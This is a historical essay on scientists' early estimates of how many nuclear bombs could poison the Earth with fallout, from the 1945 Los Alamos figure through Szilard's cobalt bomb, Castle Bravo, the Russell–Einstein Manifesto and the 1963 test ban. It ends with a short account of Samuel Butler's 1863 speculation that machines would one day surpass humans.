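The earliest estimate was also the lowest. In 1945, Los Alamos scientists wrote that about "10 to 100 Supers" would be enough to endanger the human race. The historian Alex Wellerstein shared part of the declassified document in 2014. Business Insider's *Here's how many 'super nukes' American scientists thought it would take* gives the wording but doesn't name the document.

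Nobody had yet worked out how to build a Super. The scientists assumed they could add as much deuterium as they liked, and so reach a yield of 10 to 100 megatons. They expected the worst worldwide damage to come from "radioactive poisons", which the uranium in the bombs would release into the atmosphere. Wellerstein told Business Insider that such poisoning meant raising background radioactivity until it caused enough cancers, birth defects and genetic damage to interfere with human life and reproduction.

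That would fall far short of killing everyone. A population with far more cancer and far fewer healthy children would suffer terribly, but it could still number in the billions. Gizmodo's *In 1945, Scientists Calculated How Many Nukes Could Destroy The World* nevertheless reported that the radiation would be enough to wipe out the human race, and Wellerstein himself tweeted about ending the world.

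The estimate also spans a hundredfold range, from 100 megatons (ten 10-megaton Supers) to 10,000 megatons (a hundred 100-megaton Supers). Wellerstein points out that the higher total matches the amount of fission that Project SUNSHINE, a 1953 government study, estimated would raise background radioactivity to highly dangerous levels.

Teller made a related argument in public. According to Time's *The New Improved Attack*, he expected future bombs to be perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the wartime ones, and thought their radioactive products, carried on the westerly winds, might do more damage than the blast. He had in mind a weapon to use against an enemy, but the winds would also carry the radioactive products beyond the enemy's borders.

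### Reines's three bombs per person

Frederick Reines, a Los Alamos physicist who later won a Nobel Prize for detecting the neutrino, estimated how many ordinary atomic bombs would give people all over the world a chosen dose of radiation. His estimate appeared in a secret 1947 report, *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (LAMS-542).

Reines measured dose in *roentgens* (R), a unit based on how much X-rays or gamma rays ionise air. One roentgen produces about 2 billion pairs of charged particles in each cubic centimetre of air. He took 500 R as the lethal dose. If people receive that much within a few days and get no medical care, somewhat more than half die. They are more likely to survive if the same dose is spread over years, because the body repairs some of the damage.

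Reines started from a Nagasaki-type bomb in which 20 per cent of the plutonium splits. This gives about 4 × 10²⁴ fissions, equivalent to a yield of roughly 28 kilotons. He then supposed that the fission products from *n* such bombs had spread evenly through a layer of air around the whole Earth. In the simplest version, where the air has the same density throughout the layer, the concentration is

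fissions per cm³ = n × 4 × 10²⁴ / (4πR² × (h₂ − h₁))

where R is the Earth's radius in centimetres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the bottom and top of the layer. He added up all the gamma radiation that these fission products would emit from one hour after the explosion onwards, and worked out how much of it would reach a person on the ground. In a second version he let the air thin out with height, as it really does.

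The number of bombs depends mostly on how high the radioactive material floats. Based on experience, Reines thought it "reasonably realistic" to assume a height of 5,000 to 15,000 feet, or even higher. Gamma rays travel only about 300 metres through air, on average, before being absorbed. About 1 per cent of the radiation can get straight down through 5,000 feet of air, and rays coming in at a slant have further to go. Reines therefore estimated that it would take about 20 billion bombs to produce a dose of 1,000 R, or 10 billion for 500 R. He remarked that a lethal effect over the entire world would take about three bombs for every person.

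He also calculated how many bombs it would take if all the material lay on the ground, where no air would shield people from it. In that case, only about 900,000 bombs would be enough for 1,000 R, or 450,000 for 500 R.

Reines thought his calculation was "probably only good to a factor of 20". He had left out beta radiation, leftover plutonium and anything that the bombs' neutrons made radioactive, but he doubted that these would change the result by even a factor of two. He also thought it mattered little whether the air of the northern and southern hemispheres mixed. The result depends most on whether the material is assumed to stay in the air or settle on the ground, and he had little evidence about that. Assuming that it settles cuts the number of bombs by a factor of more than 20,000.

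Both cases are unrealistic. Rain and gravity bring fission products down over days, months or years, so they neither stay aloft for good nor land an hour after the explosion. Their radiation falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so it is down to about a hundredth of its one-hour strength after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks. Most of it is gone before the material has spread around the world, so the true number of bombs must be well above 450,000.

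Reines noticed part of another problem with the figure of 10 billion. He wrote that the radiation from the explosion itself was far from negligible, since each bomb would directly affect about 2 square miles. At that rate, 100 million bombs would cover the entire planet, oceans included, so direct radiation would kill everyone with a hundredth of the bombs needed to poison the air.

Reines also calculated how many bombs it would take to give people as much radiation as they already receive from cosmic rays, about 0.00007 R a day. He warned that even this dose might not be harmless. Cosmic rays affect how often fruit flies mutate, which suggested to him that there might be wider biological effects.

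Much of the large difference between the 1945 and 1947 estimates comes from the size of the bombs. A 100-megaton Super has more than 3,000 times the yield of the bomb Reines assumed. His 450,000 bombs, with the material on the ground, come to about 12,000 megatons, which is close to the 10,000 megatons at the top of the 1945 range. The rest of the difference arises because the scientists of 1945 estimated how many bombs would make radioactivity dangerous, while Reines estimated how many would make it lethal.

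### Carbon-14 and the tolerance dose

By the autumn of 1949 the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and the American government had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, who recommended against developing it in October. Most of them said they were alarmed about the worldwide radioactivity that even a few very large bombs might produce.

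A month later, *Radioactive Contamination of the Atmosphere by Super Bombs* (Anderson, 1949) covered a form of contamination that Reines had left out. A hydrogen bomb releases huge numbers of neutrons. Nitrogen in the air captures many of them and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. Half of any amount of carbon-14 decays in about 5,700 years, its *half-life*. Plants take it up as carbon dioxide, and it reaches people through food.

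Anderson defined a Super as a bomb with 1,000 times the energy of the better bombs in the stockpile, or 40 megatons. It would release 8 × 10²⁸ neutrons and make almost 2 tonnes of carbon-14. About 34 of them would produce as much carbon-14 as exists naturally on Earth, but natural carbon-14 is a very weak source of radiation, and Anderson found that it would take 1,200 Supers to reach the *tolerance dose*.

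The tolerance dose, the limit for hospital staff and atomic workers, was 0.3 *rep* a week. (One rep had roughly the effect of one roentgen on living tissue.) At that rate, a person would take 32 years to accumulate 500 rep. The dose is about seven times today's limit for radiation workers, so nobody would now call it safe for the general public, but it would not come close to killing everyone.

Anderson also assumed, pessimistically, that all the carbon-14 would stay in the air and that the human body would contain it in the same proportion as the air did. Anderson admitted that these assumptions contradict each other, since carbon that has entered living things is no longer in the air, but both raise the estimate of harm. By Anderson's figures, the air contains only about 1.5 per cent of the carbon that circulates between air, sea and living things, so the concentration of carbon-14 would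 fall about seventyfold once it had mixed with the rest of that carbon.

The limit set by fission products was harder to estimate. A Super would produce about 40 times as much of them as an ordinary bomb, so Anderson suggested taking the number of ordinary bombs the world could tolerate, which nobody knew, and dividing it by 40. Anderson warned that fission products might set a lower limit than 1,200, because biologists understood them much less well than carbon, and some might build up in the body and have unexpected effects.

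### Szilard's calculation

President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. On 12 February Albert Einstein warned that, if the effort succeeded, "radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere, and hence annihilation of any life on earth" would become technically possible. Two weeks later Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1950) discussed the decision in *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb*, an edition of the national radio programme University of Chicago Round Table. Szilard, one of the four speakers, had asked for the discussion because he thought Truman had not explained to the public what the bomb meant.

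Bethe said that carbon-14 from a large number of hydrogen bombs might poison the air for 5,000 years and make life impossible. Szilard answered that ordinary hydrogen bombs would endanger life only in very large numbers, but he was worried about a deliberately altered bomb. Most elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons, so a builder could add an element that the explosion would turn into a dangerous, long-lived substance, which would drift around the world and settle as dust.

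Szilard supposed that the substance would last five years, and estimated that it would take about 50 tons of neutrons to kill everybody on Earth, which would require 500 tons of heavy hydrogen. He didn't name the element when he gave this figure, but cobalt fits the description, because its radioactive form, cobalt-60, has a half-life of 5.3 years. The idea became known as the *cobalt bomb*.

The danger from fallout depends heavily on its half-life. Fission products are most radioactive in the first hours, so people who stay in a good shelter for a few weeks can avoid most of the dose. A substance that lasted for thousands of years would release its energy too slowly to kill anyone quickly. Cobalt-60 decays slowly enough to spread around the world and outlast most people's food supplies, but fast enough to be deadly.

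Szilard's arithmetic is reasonably accurate. Fifty tons of neutrons would make about 3 × 10³¹ radioactive atoms. Modern dose figures imply that if these were spread evenly over the Earth's surface, someone in the open would receive about 5 R a day, or 500 R in a little over three months. The dose rate would take about 30 years to fall to 0.1 R a day, which Reines had used as the legal daily limit.

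Under Anderson's assumptions, producing 50 tons of neutrons would take roughly 350 Supers with a combined yield of about 14,000 megatons. The early counts can be compared using the yields calculated from each set of assumptions.

| Estimate | Harm | Number of bombs | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945 | Dangerous background radiation | 10 to 100 Supers | 100 to 10,000 megatons |
| Reines, material on the ground | 500 R to everyone | 450,000 atomic bombs | 12,000 megatons |
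| Reines, material in the air | 500 R to everyone | 10 billion atomic bombs | 280 million megatons |
| Anderson, carbon-14 only | Workers' tolerance dose | 1,200 Supers | 48,000 megatons |
| Szilard, 1950 | Death of everyone | About 350 Supers, altered | 14,000 megatons |

Szilard was interested in the threat to kill the whole human race, though he didn't expect anyone to want to do it. He imagined that the United States was about to win a long war against Russia, and the Russians threatened to kill everybody unless the Americans stopped. He did not think the Americans could go on. Either country could make itself invincible this way, whether or not it would carry out the threat, because nobody would dare to test it.

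Harrison Brown, the chemist chairing the discussion, asked whether a country could use radioactivity to kill its enemy's people and spare its own. Szilard said this would take far fewer bombs but depended on winds that nobody understood well enough to rely on. He thought that on that question "we leaped before we thought" in deciding to make hydrogen bombs. Brown drew the "ironical conclusion" that it was easier to kill everyone in the world than just some of them, and Szilard agreed.

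Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that other physicists disliked this sort of talk. They objected that nobody knew how much continued radiation it took to kill a person, that preventives or cures might exist, and that nobody knew how hydrogen bombs would work or how soon. The first objection was fair. A lethal dose measured from brief exposures is little help in predicting what 5 R a day does to someone over several months, although it would be rash to expect many people to survive it for years.

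James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, checked Szilard's claim in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October. He didn't find a mistake that ruled the idea out, but he thought it would require an enormous device and industrial effort, and he doubted that the dust would spread evenly. Uneven spread is a serious problem for the claim that the bomb would cause extinction, because Szilard had calculated only an average dose, by dividing a quantity of radioactive material by the area of the Earth. Dust comes down mostly where it rains, so some places would get much less than the average. Killing the people there would take much more material than the average suggests.

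### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Ten years later Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, took Szilard's threat further. In his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he imagined a Doomsday Machine whose only function was to destroy all human life. A computer would automatically set off the machine, buried deep underground, if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Time's *Fy for Doomsday* complained that Kahn discussed the machine as calmly as if it were "a bug killer" while giving few technical details.

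Kahn didn't need the details, because his argument was about deterrence. Retaliating after an attack brings nobody back, so an attacker may doubt that the victim will carry out a threat to do it. Szilard had relied on the enemy being too frightened to test the threat. Kahn's machine retaliates without a human decision, so nobody can back out after the attack.

Kahn then listed what a deterrent should be: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine does well on most of these, arguably better than real weapons. It fails on control, because nobody could stop it from killing everyone if it malfunctioned or an enemy miscalculated. Kahn concluded that no one should build it. He also used it against strategists who wanted to rely on the threat of all-out retaliation, since their plans had some of the same faults. They had to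 explain why deterrence justified the risk of killing hundreds of millions of people if it didn't justify the risk of killing everyone.

Kahn did not believe that an actual nuclear war would end humanity. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece that presents him as a model of technocratic indifference, quotes his view that such a war might kill as many as 160 million Americans and still "not preclude normal and happy lives" for most survivors and their descendants. He was right to distinguish the deaths of 160 million people from the death of everyone, but he was absurdly optimistic about life after the war.

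Kahn's book prompted the physicist W. H. Clark to write about such weapons in the *Bulletin*. According to Time, Clark thought that the United States and the Soviet Union could already build something close to a Doomsday bomb, and that smaller nations might manage it too. His view is hard to reconcile with Arnold's doubts, and a bomb that was only "close to" a Doomsday bomb might not kill the last survivors, which is the hard part.

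### *On the Beach* and later assessments

Most people learned of the idea of death by worldwide radioactivity from a novel, Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957). In it, a war fought partly with cobalt bombs has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere. The radioactivity drifts slowly south, and the people of Melbourne keep gardening and racing cars while they wait to die.

The physicist Freeman Dyson admired Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, but wrote in *Weapons and Hope* (1984) that almost all its technical details were wrong. He argued that cobalt would not make large hydrogen bombs much deadlier. The radioactivity would fall in patches and at different times rather than spread evenly over the world, and people could protect themselves with a few feet of earth. No country could have had enough megatons by the date of Shute's war to give the whole planet a lethal dose. Dyson still thought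 the story succeeded in making readers understand that nuclear war means death, as Shute had intended.

His first point is the most debatable. Fission products would do most of the killing in the first few weeks, but after a year or two cobalt-60 would be far more dangerous. His point about patchiness is stronger, and military studies had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. In the mid-1950s the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project (AFSWP) assessed the danger to human life from the debris of large numbers of nuclear weapons and found that, area for area, the local hazard would always equal or exceed the worldwide one.

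*Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1970s report by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (reproduced by Atomic Archive), explains why. Most of the radiation hazard comes from substances with half-lives of seconds to a few months, which generally fall a short distance downwind of the explosion. Doses high enough to cause developmental defects, about 20 R or more, would probably occur only in areas of heavy local fallout within the warring countries. The agency drew on a National Academy of Sciences study of a war with 10,000 megatons of explosions, equal to the top of the 1945 estimate.

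Weapons tests provide a rough check. The bombs tested in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980 had a combined fission yield of about 190 megatons. The United Nations committee that tracks radiation exposure estimates that the average person's dose from them peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts for the year, a few per cent of what people receive from natural sources. Scaled up in proportion, 10,000 megatons of fission would give an average dose of about 6 millisieverts in the worst year, or 0.6 R (for gamma rays, 1 R is roughly 10 millisieverts). A war would not scatter its debris exactly as the tests did, and people near the explosions would receive vastly more than the average. But that average is nearly a thousand times too small to kill everyone, so only a very large error would change the conclusion.

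Wellerstein told Business Insider that American and Russian arsenals have since shrunk so much that over-irradiating the planet is "probably not a real" threat, even in a full nuclear exchange. He was more concerned about how smoke from the fires would affect the climate. The danger from a very large set of cobalt bombs is harder to rule out, because nobody has tested how evenly the dust would settle, but no country is known to have built such a set.

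The people in real danger from radioactivity were those downwind, such as the crew of a Japanese fishing boat exposed to fallout from the Castle Bravo test in 1954. The test frightened the public far more than any secret estimate of how many bombs would poison the Earth. It also helped prompt the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which warned in 1955 that a war with many hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

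## Hydrogen-bomb fallout and the scientists' public warnings

### The advisers' report of October 1949

When Szilard warned radio listeners about the hydrogen bomb in February 1950, the government had already received, and kept secret, a warning from its own advisers. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, had asked Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none endorsed such an effort.

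In 1949, the General Advisory Committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Its members worried about how large the bomb could get. Once a fission bomb had ignited the deuterium, the builders could make the explosion bigger simply by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. A ship could deliver a bomb of practically any size, including one too heavy for an aircraft.

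The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise not to build it. According to York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Conant wrote the annex they signed. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed another, which proposed that the United States invite other countries to join the promise. They thought other countries would probably catch a country that cheated, because instruments could detect a test from far away.

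Conant wrote that using the Super would mean a decision "to slaughter a vast number of civilians", and that radioactivity from a few very large bombs might have global effects. A weapon with no upper limit on its power "might become a weapon of genocide". He also thought reasonable people everywhere would see it as an intolerable threat to humanity's future, though he made this point partly to show how much the bomb would damage America's reputation.

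Fermi and Rabi wrote more about ethics and less about worldwide radioactivity. They expected one bomb to destroy 150 to 1,000 square miles, leave large areas uninhabitable for a long time, and have other effects that nobody could foresee. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and thought that even knowing how to build one endangered all of humanity.

None of the eight explained how everyone might die or gave a calculation to support the alarm about a few bombs. Anderson's carbon-14 estimate a month later was much less frightening.

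Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. Supporters of the Super, led by Teller, had argued that the Soviet Union would build one sooner or later, and that going without it might amount to surrender. York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore laboratory, examined this argument after the government declassified most of the report in 1974. In his worst plausible case, the United States starts work in earnest only after the Soviet test of August 1953, which got part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union then tests a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it did in reality. York estimated that the Americans would still have tested their own between September 1955 and April 1956. Until then they would have had a large stock of fission bombs, including a 500-kiloton design. He thought restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement, but that the risk was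 small enough to make it worth trying. York was judging in hindsight, however, and nobody in 1949 knew how fast Soviet scientists would work.

### What Castle Bravo revealed

The committee had wanted the government to tell the public what a hydrogen bomb would do, but most people found out about fallout because of an accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo, the first of the Castle series, on a coral reef at Bikini. Its planners expected about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

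The fireball touched the reef and drew up a huge amount of pulverised coral, and the bomb's radioactive products condensed on the grains. Grains that heavy fall within hours, while still intensely radioactive. A bomb that explodes high in the air leaves much finer dust, which can take months to settle and loses most of its radioactivity before it lands.

The AEC released its measurements eleven months later. *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, by AEC chairman Lewis Strauss (1955), described a cigar-shaped contaminated area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. In about 7,000 square miles of it, survival might have depended on leaving promptly or taking shelter. The AEC estimated what would have happened to people who stayed outdoors for the first 36 hours.

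| Distance downwind | Dose in 36 hours | Share of people in serious danger of dying |
|---|---|---|
| 110 miles | 2,000 R | Nearly all |
| 160 miles | 500 R | About half |
| 190 miles | 300 R | 5 to 10 per cent |
| 220 miles or more | Not stated | Probably none |

The AEC calculated that sheltering in the basement of an ordinary house would cut the radiation dose to a tenth, and in a cellar under three feet of earth to about one five-thousandth.

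Fallout reached inhabited islands the same day. American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 of their own personnel, but the people of Rongelap Atoll waited two days. The AEC put radiation exposure at about 150 R at the southern end of the atoll, where they lived, and 2,300 R at the northern end, which would probably have killed them all. *The Bravo Accident* puts the number of islanders exposed at 239. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Department, put it at about 665, probably because they count people on islands that nobody evacuated. According to the National Security Archive, the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for 55 per cent of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

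The 23 crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, were 14 miles outside the zone the US Navy had told ships to avoid. Later research estimated their dose at about 290 R. When they reached port two weeks after the accident, the American government could no longer keep it quiet. One crew member, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver disease, which the radiation may have worsened.

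Bravo showed that the area one bomb could make deadly was about seven times as large as Fermi and Rabi had estimated, but this was still a small part of the planet. Covering the Earth's roughly 57 million square miles of land would take some 8,000 Bravos, or 120,000 megatons, even if their fallout patterns fitted together without gaps. Many people in the covered area would also take shelter in cellars. Bravo was strong evidence that a war could kill people hundreds of miles from any target, including people in neutral countries, but weak evidence that it could kill everyone.

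### Muller's fruit flies

People too far away to get a dangerous dose worried instead about genetic damage. In 1927 Hermann Muller, then at the University of Texas at Austin (2010), reported in *Science* that X-rays cause changes, or *mutations*, in the genes of fruit flies, and that the flies pass these on to their descendants. He had bred his flies so that if an irradiated male carried a new lethal mutation on his X chromosome, the daughter who inherited it would have no sons. By counting the families without sons, he found that heavy doses raised the mutation rate about 150-fold.

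Muller thought most mutations were bound to be harmful. In his 1946 Nobel lecture, quoted in TalkOrigins' *Muller and Mutations*, he compared them to alterations "made blindly in a complicated apparatus", which usually damage it. A mutant gene copies itself as faithfully as a normal one, so the harm can reappear generations later in people who were never near a bomb. He ended the lecture by warning that atomic energy was "a potent source of permanent contamination" (Proto, 2016).

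His argument about fallout also depended on there being no dose too small to matter. If a thousandth of the dose causes a thousandth of the mutations, a tiny dose to billions of people harms a great many of them. Muller told his Nobel audience that there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold". Calabrese (2012), in *Muller's Nobel Prize Lecture*, accuses him of deception, because he already knew of an experiment by Ernst Caspari and Curt Stern that seemed to contradict this. Muller did sound more confident than he should have, but one experiment on flies couldn't establish a safe dose. Radiation-protection agencies still assume, as a precaution, that no dose is safe.

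By late 1954 the subject had reached the newspapers. In *Shadow of the Atom Lies Over Human Race*, the first article of a series in the Washington *Evening Star*, Henry (1954) asked whether an invisible, slow-acting poison was at work on humanity. In *The Genetic Effects of High Energy Irradiation of Human Populations*, the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant (1955) asked a more useful question: "How much, of what, is happening to how many people?"

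*Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, the record of a congressional hearing, includes an estimate that a dose of 10 R to an entire population might add between a sixth and a quarter to the harmful mutations that arise naturally in each generation. About 4 per cent of babies are born with genetic defects. If every generation received 10 R, that share would eventually rise to nearly 5 per cent. Strauss put the average American's dose from all tests up to early 1955 at 0.1 R, a hundredth of the dose in that estimate and about the same as one chest X-ray.

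An increase from 4 to 5 per cent would mean misery for millions of families, but it wouldn't end the species. Mutations could do that only if they left the survivors of a war unable to replace themselves, and the doses needed would kill most people directly. Studies of children whose parents survived Hiroshima and Nagasaki have found no clear increase in hereditary disease. Muller gave good reason to see fallout as a danger to later generations, but he had not found a way for it to cause extinction.

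### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", about nuclear war. He then wanted scientists to put their authority behind the same warning, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. He drafted a statement and sent it to Einstein, who signed it in April 1955, a few days before he died. Russell presented it to the press in London on 9 July.

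Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) gives the full text and lists the eleven signatories. They include Muller; Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had warned about explosive transmutations twenty years earlier; and Percy Bridgman, who had objected to the underwater test at Bikini. Russell had deliberately looked for people who disagreed about politics, and Joliot-Curie was a communist while Bridgman was not.

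The signatories introduce themselves as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". They make this strong claim with little hedging and before giving any evidence. They then distinguish the destruction of cities from the end of humanity more carefully than most people did. They write that the world might recover within a few centuries if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, but they are more worried about fallout.

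The Russell-Einstein Manifesto explains that a bomb exploded near the ground or under water throws radioactive particles into the upper air, which "sink gradually" and come down as deadly dust or rain. It says this dust harmed the Japanese fishermen. But the fishermen were exposed to coarse, fresh coral dust, which is far more dangerous than the fine dust that circles the world. The harm to them therefore couldn't show that fallout would be deadly everywhere, and the Manifesto includes no calculation showing that it would be.

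According to the most important sentence, "No one knows how widely" the lethal particles might spread, but "the best authorities are unanimous" that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". This describes the experts as agreeing only that extinction is possible, not that it is likely. The copy quoted in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* has the weaker "might possibly".

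In the next sentence, the signatories say people fear that if many hydrogen bombs are used "there will be universal death", sudden for a minority and slow for the rest. They don't say who fears this or how many bombs "many" is. They are more careful a few lines later, where they write that no expert calls the worst results certain, but "no one can be sure that they will not be realized". But they drop all the qualifications when they ask whether we shall "put an end to the human race" or renounce war. A reader who remembered only that question would think that extinction was the expected result of a war.

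The claim that the experts were unanimous was roughly true if it meant that no serious expert was certain that extinction was impossible. In 1955 nobody could rule out an unforeseen effect of thousands of hydrogen bombs, and Bethe and Szilard had both said publicly that enough of them might make life impossible. But most readers would take the claim to mean that the leading experts thought worldwide fallout could plausibly kill everyone, and the experts disagreed about that. James Arnold had published his doubts about Szilard's version in 1950. The military's own studies found that fallout would be worst near the explosions. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, argued in *The Radioactive Fallout and Radioactive Strontium* (Libby 1956) that the long-term effects of fallout from large bombs were smaller than people generally supposed. He was defending his employer's tests, but he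 also had access to Project SUNSHINE's measurements, and Russell did not.

The signatories also wrote that "the men who know most are the most gloomy", and that they had found no sign of politics influencing experts' views. Readers could not check the first claim while so much of the evidence was secret. The claim about politics was naive, given how closely scientists' opinions of fallout matched their opinions of the arms race.

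Some experts still think nuclear war could cause extinction, but for a different reason. In October 2026 a commission organised by the medical journal *The Lancet* judged nuclear war to be one of two threats with "extinction potential" this century, though the likelihood was low. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the commission emphasised famine, which could reach countries far from the fighting. The signatories of 1955 had not considered that nuclear war might darken the sky and cause crops to fail.

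### Pugwash and the Doomsday Clock

The Manifesto called for scientists to meet and assess the danger. The first meeting took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. According to the Pugwash organization's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, the Manifesto led directly to this meeting and the conferences that followed. The conferences gave American and Soviet scientists a place to talk privately when their governments were barely talking.

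The 22 scientists at the first conference, among them Szilard and Muller, jointly estimated that the tests of the previous six years would cause about 100,000 extra cases of leukaemia and bone cancer over the next thirty years. They said that the true number might be several times larger or smaller, and that nobody would ever be able to identify these cases among about 10 million others. This claim was much narrower than the Manifesto's and much better supported, and scientists from both sides of the Cold War had endorsed it.

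The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had published Bethe's reply about the underwater test, reached a wider public. Its best-known warning is the Doomsday Clock, which uses minutes to midnight to show how close the editors think the world is to catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the clock for the cover in 1947 and set it at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. In 1953, after both superpowers had tested devices that used fusion, the editor moved it to two minutes. According to Lifehacker's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018), the editor alone chose the setting until 1973. A board of experts now chooses it.

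On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board cites the nuclear arms race, climate change, biological threats, artificial intelligence and the spread of autocracy. The website still showed the same setting alongside the Bulletin's *November 2026* issue.

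The University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained* calls the Clock a metaphor intended to warn people and get them to act. The Clock does that well, but it doesn't measure risk. The board has no formula for turning dangers into seconds, so a four-second move doesn't show that the chance of extinction has gone up by any particular amount. Midnight can also mean the end of civilisation or some other global catastrophe, and the Clock has counted climate change only since 2007, so the settings of 1953 and 2026 don't cover the same dangers.

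### Pauling against Teller

The argument over fallout soon turned from nuclear war to nuclear tests. Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and another signatory of the Manifesto, debated Teller on San Francisco television in February 1958. That year Pauling published *No More War!*, and Teller published *Our Nuclear Future*, written with the physicist Albert Latter.

About 75 million children were born in the world each year, and about 2 per cent of them, or 1.5 million, had serious defects that Pauling attributed to bad genes. He calculated that if testing at the current rate raised the number of mutations by 1 per cent, it would eventually add 15,000 such children a year. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture in December 1963, he gave a larger estimate that also counted carbon-14. He said that fission products from the tests would cause gross physical or mental defects in about 100,000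 children, and carbon-14 in another 1.5 million. He expected roughly ten times as many deaths before birth and in childhood.

Teller expressed the harm as an average per person. He and Latter calculated that a lifetime of fallout at the then-current level would shorten the average life by one or two days, compared with nine years for smoking a packet of cigarettes a day. Teller said fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. He also questioned whether such small doses did any harm, since no good statistics showed that they caused cancer or leukaemia, and he thought they might even be beneficial.

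Their numbers are easier to reconcile than the debate suggested, because a risk that is trivial for each person can still do enormous harm in total. If each of the 2.9 billion people then alive lost one or two days of life, the total loss would be between 8 and 16 million years. Teller was right that nobody had detected the harm, but as the scientists at Pugwash had said, harm at that level would not have shown up in statistics even if it was real. Pauling's largest figure is less certain than it sounded. Carbon-14 decays so slowly that most of the children he counted would be born in the distant future, and the total depends on assuming that tiny doses do harm in proportion to their size throughout that time.

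Teller and Pauling disagreed mainly about whether testing was worth it. Teller thought that American strength kept the peace, that the Soviet Union could cheat on a ban, and that more tests would lead to bombs with less fallout. The AEC had also argued that without the tests of 1952 and 1954, Americans would not have known how far fallout could spread in a war. Pauling thought that every test brought a war closer and harmed people who had never agreed to it. Neither man estimated that fallout from the tests would kill anywhere near everyone.

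### The 1963 test ban

Demands to stop testing had begun within weeks of Bravo. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" in April 1954, and the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium on 30 April, because they believed that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union might use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement.

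Scientists helped to change this by making fallout a public issue and by working on how to detect cheating. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists, including Muller, and researchers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a fission product that builds up in bone. Fermi and Rabi had suggested in 1949 that tests could be detected, and in the summer of 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed on a network of stations that could detect most of them. But underground tests proved harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had hoped.

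The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing later in 1958, and the Soviet Union started again in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, and in August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water, where detection was easiest. According to the National Security Archive, the outcry over Bravo ultimately led to the treaty, but that probably gives too little credit to the missile crisis and to the leaders who negotiated.

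When President Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he used arguments much like Pauling's. He said the number of children harmed by fallout might look small in the statistics, but that this was not a natural hazard. He also said a full nuclear exchange could kill more than 300 million Americans, Europeans and Russians (about a tenth of humanity at the time) in less than an hour. Teller testified against the treaty in the Senate, which approved it 80 to 19.

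The *Bulletin* moved its Clock back to twelve minutes to midnight. The three countries kept testing underground, and the treaty did not limit how many bombs they could build.

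## Early warnings about thinking machines

While chemists and physicists argued about fallout, some mathematicians who had worked on early computers asked whether people might build machines they could no longer control. The English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, had set out the idea nearly a century earlier, in an 1863 letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*.

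### Butler's domesticated humans

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to machinery. He wrote that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day, much faster than any animal had evolved. People did for machines what natural selection does for animals, by keeping the useful ones and building more like them. Butler compared the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, once a broad foot for the pipe to stand on, to a vestigial organ. He concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that in time machines would "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

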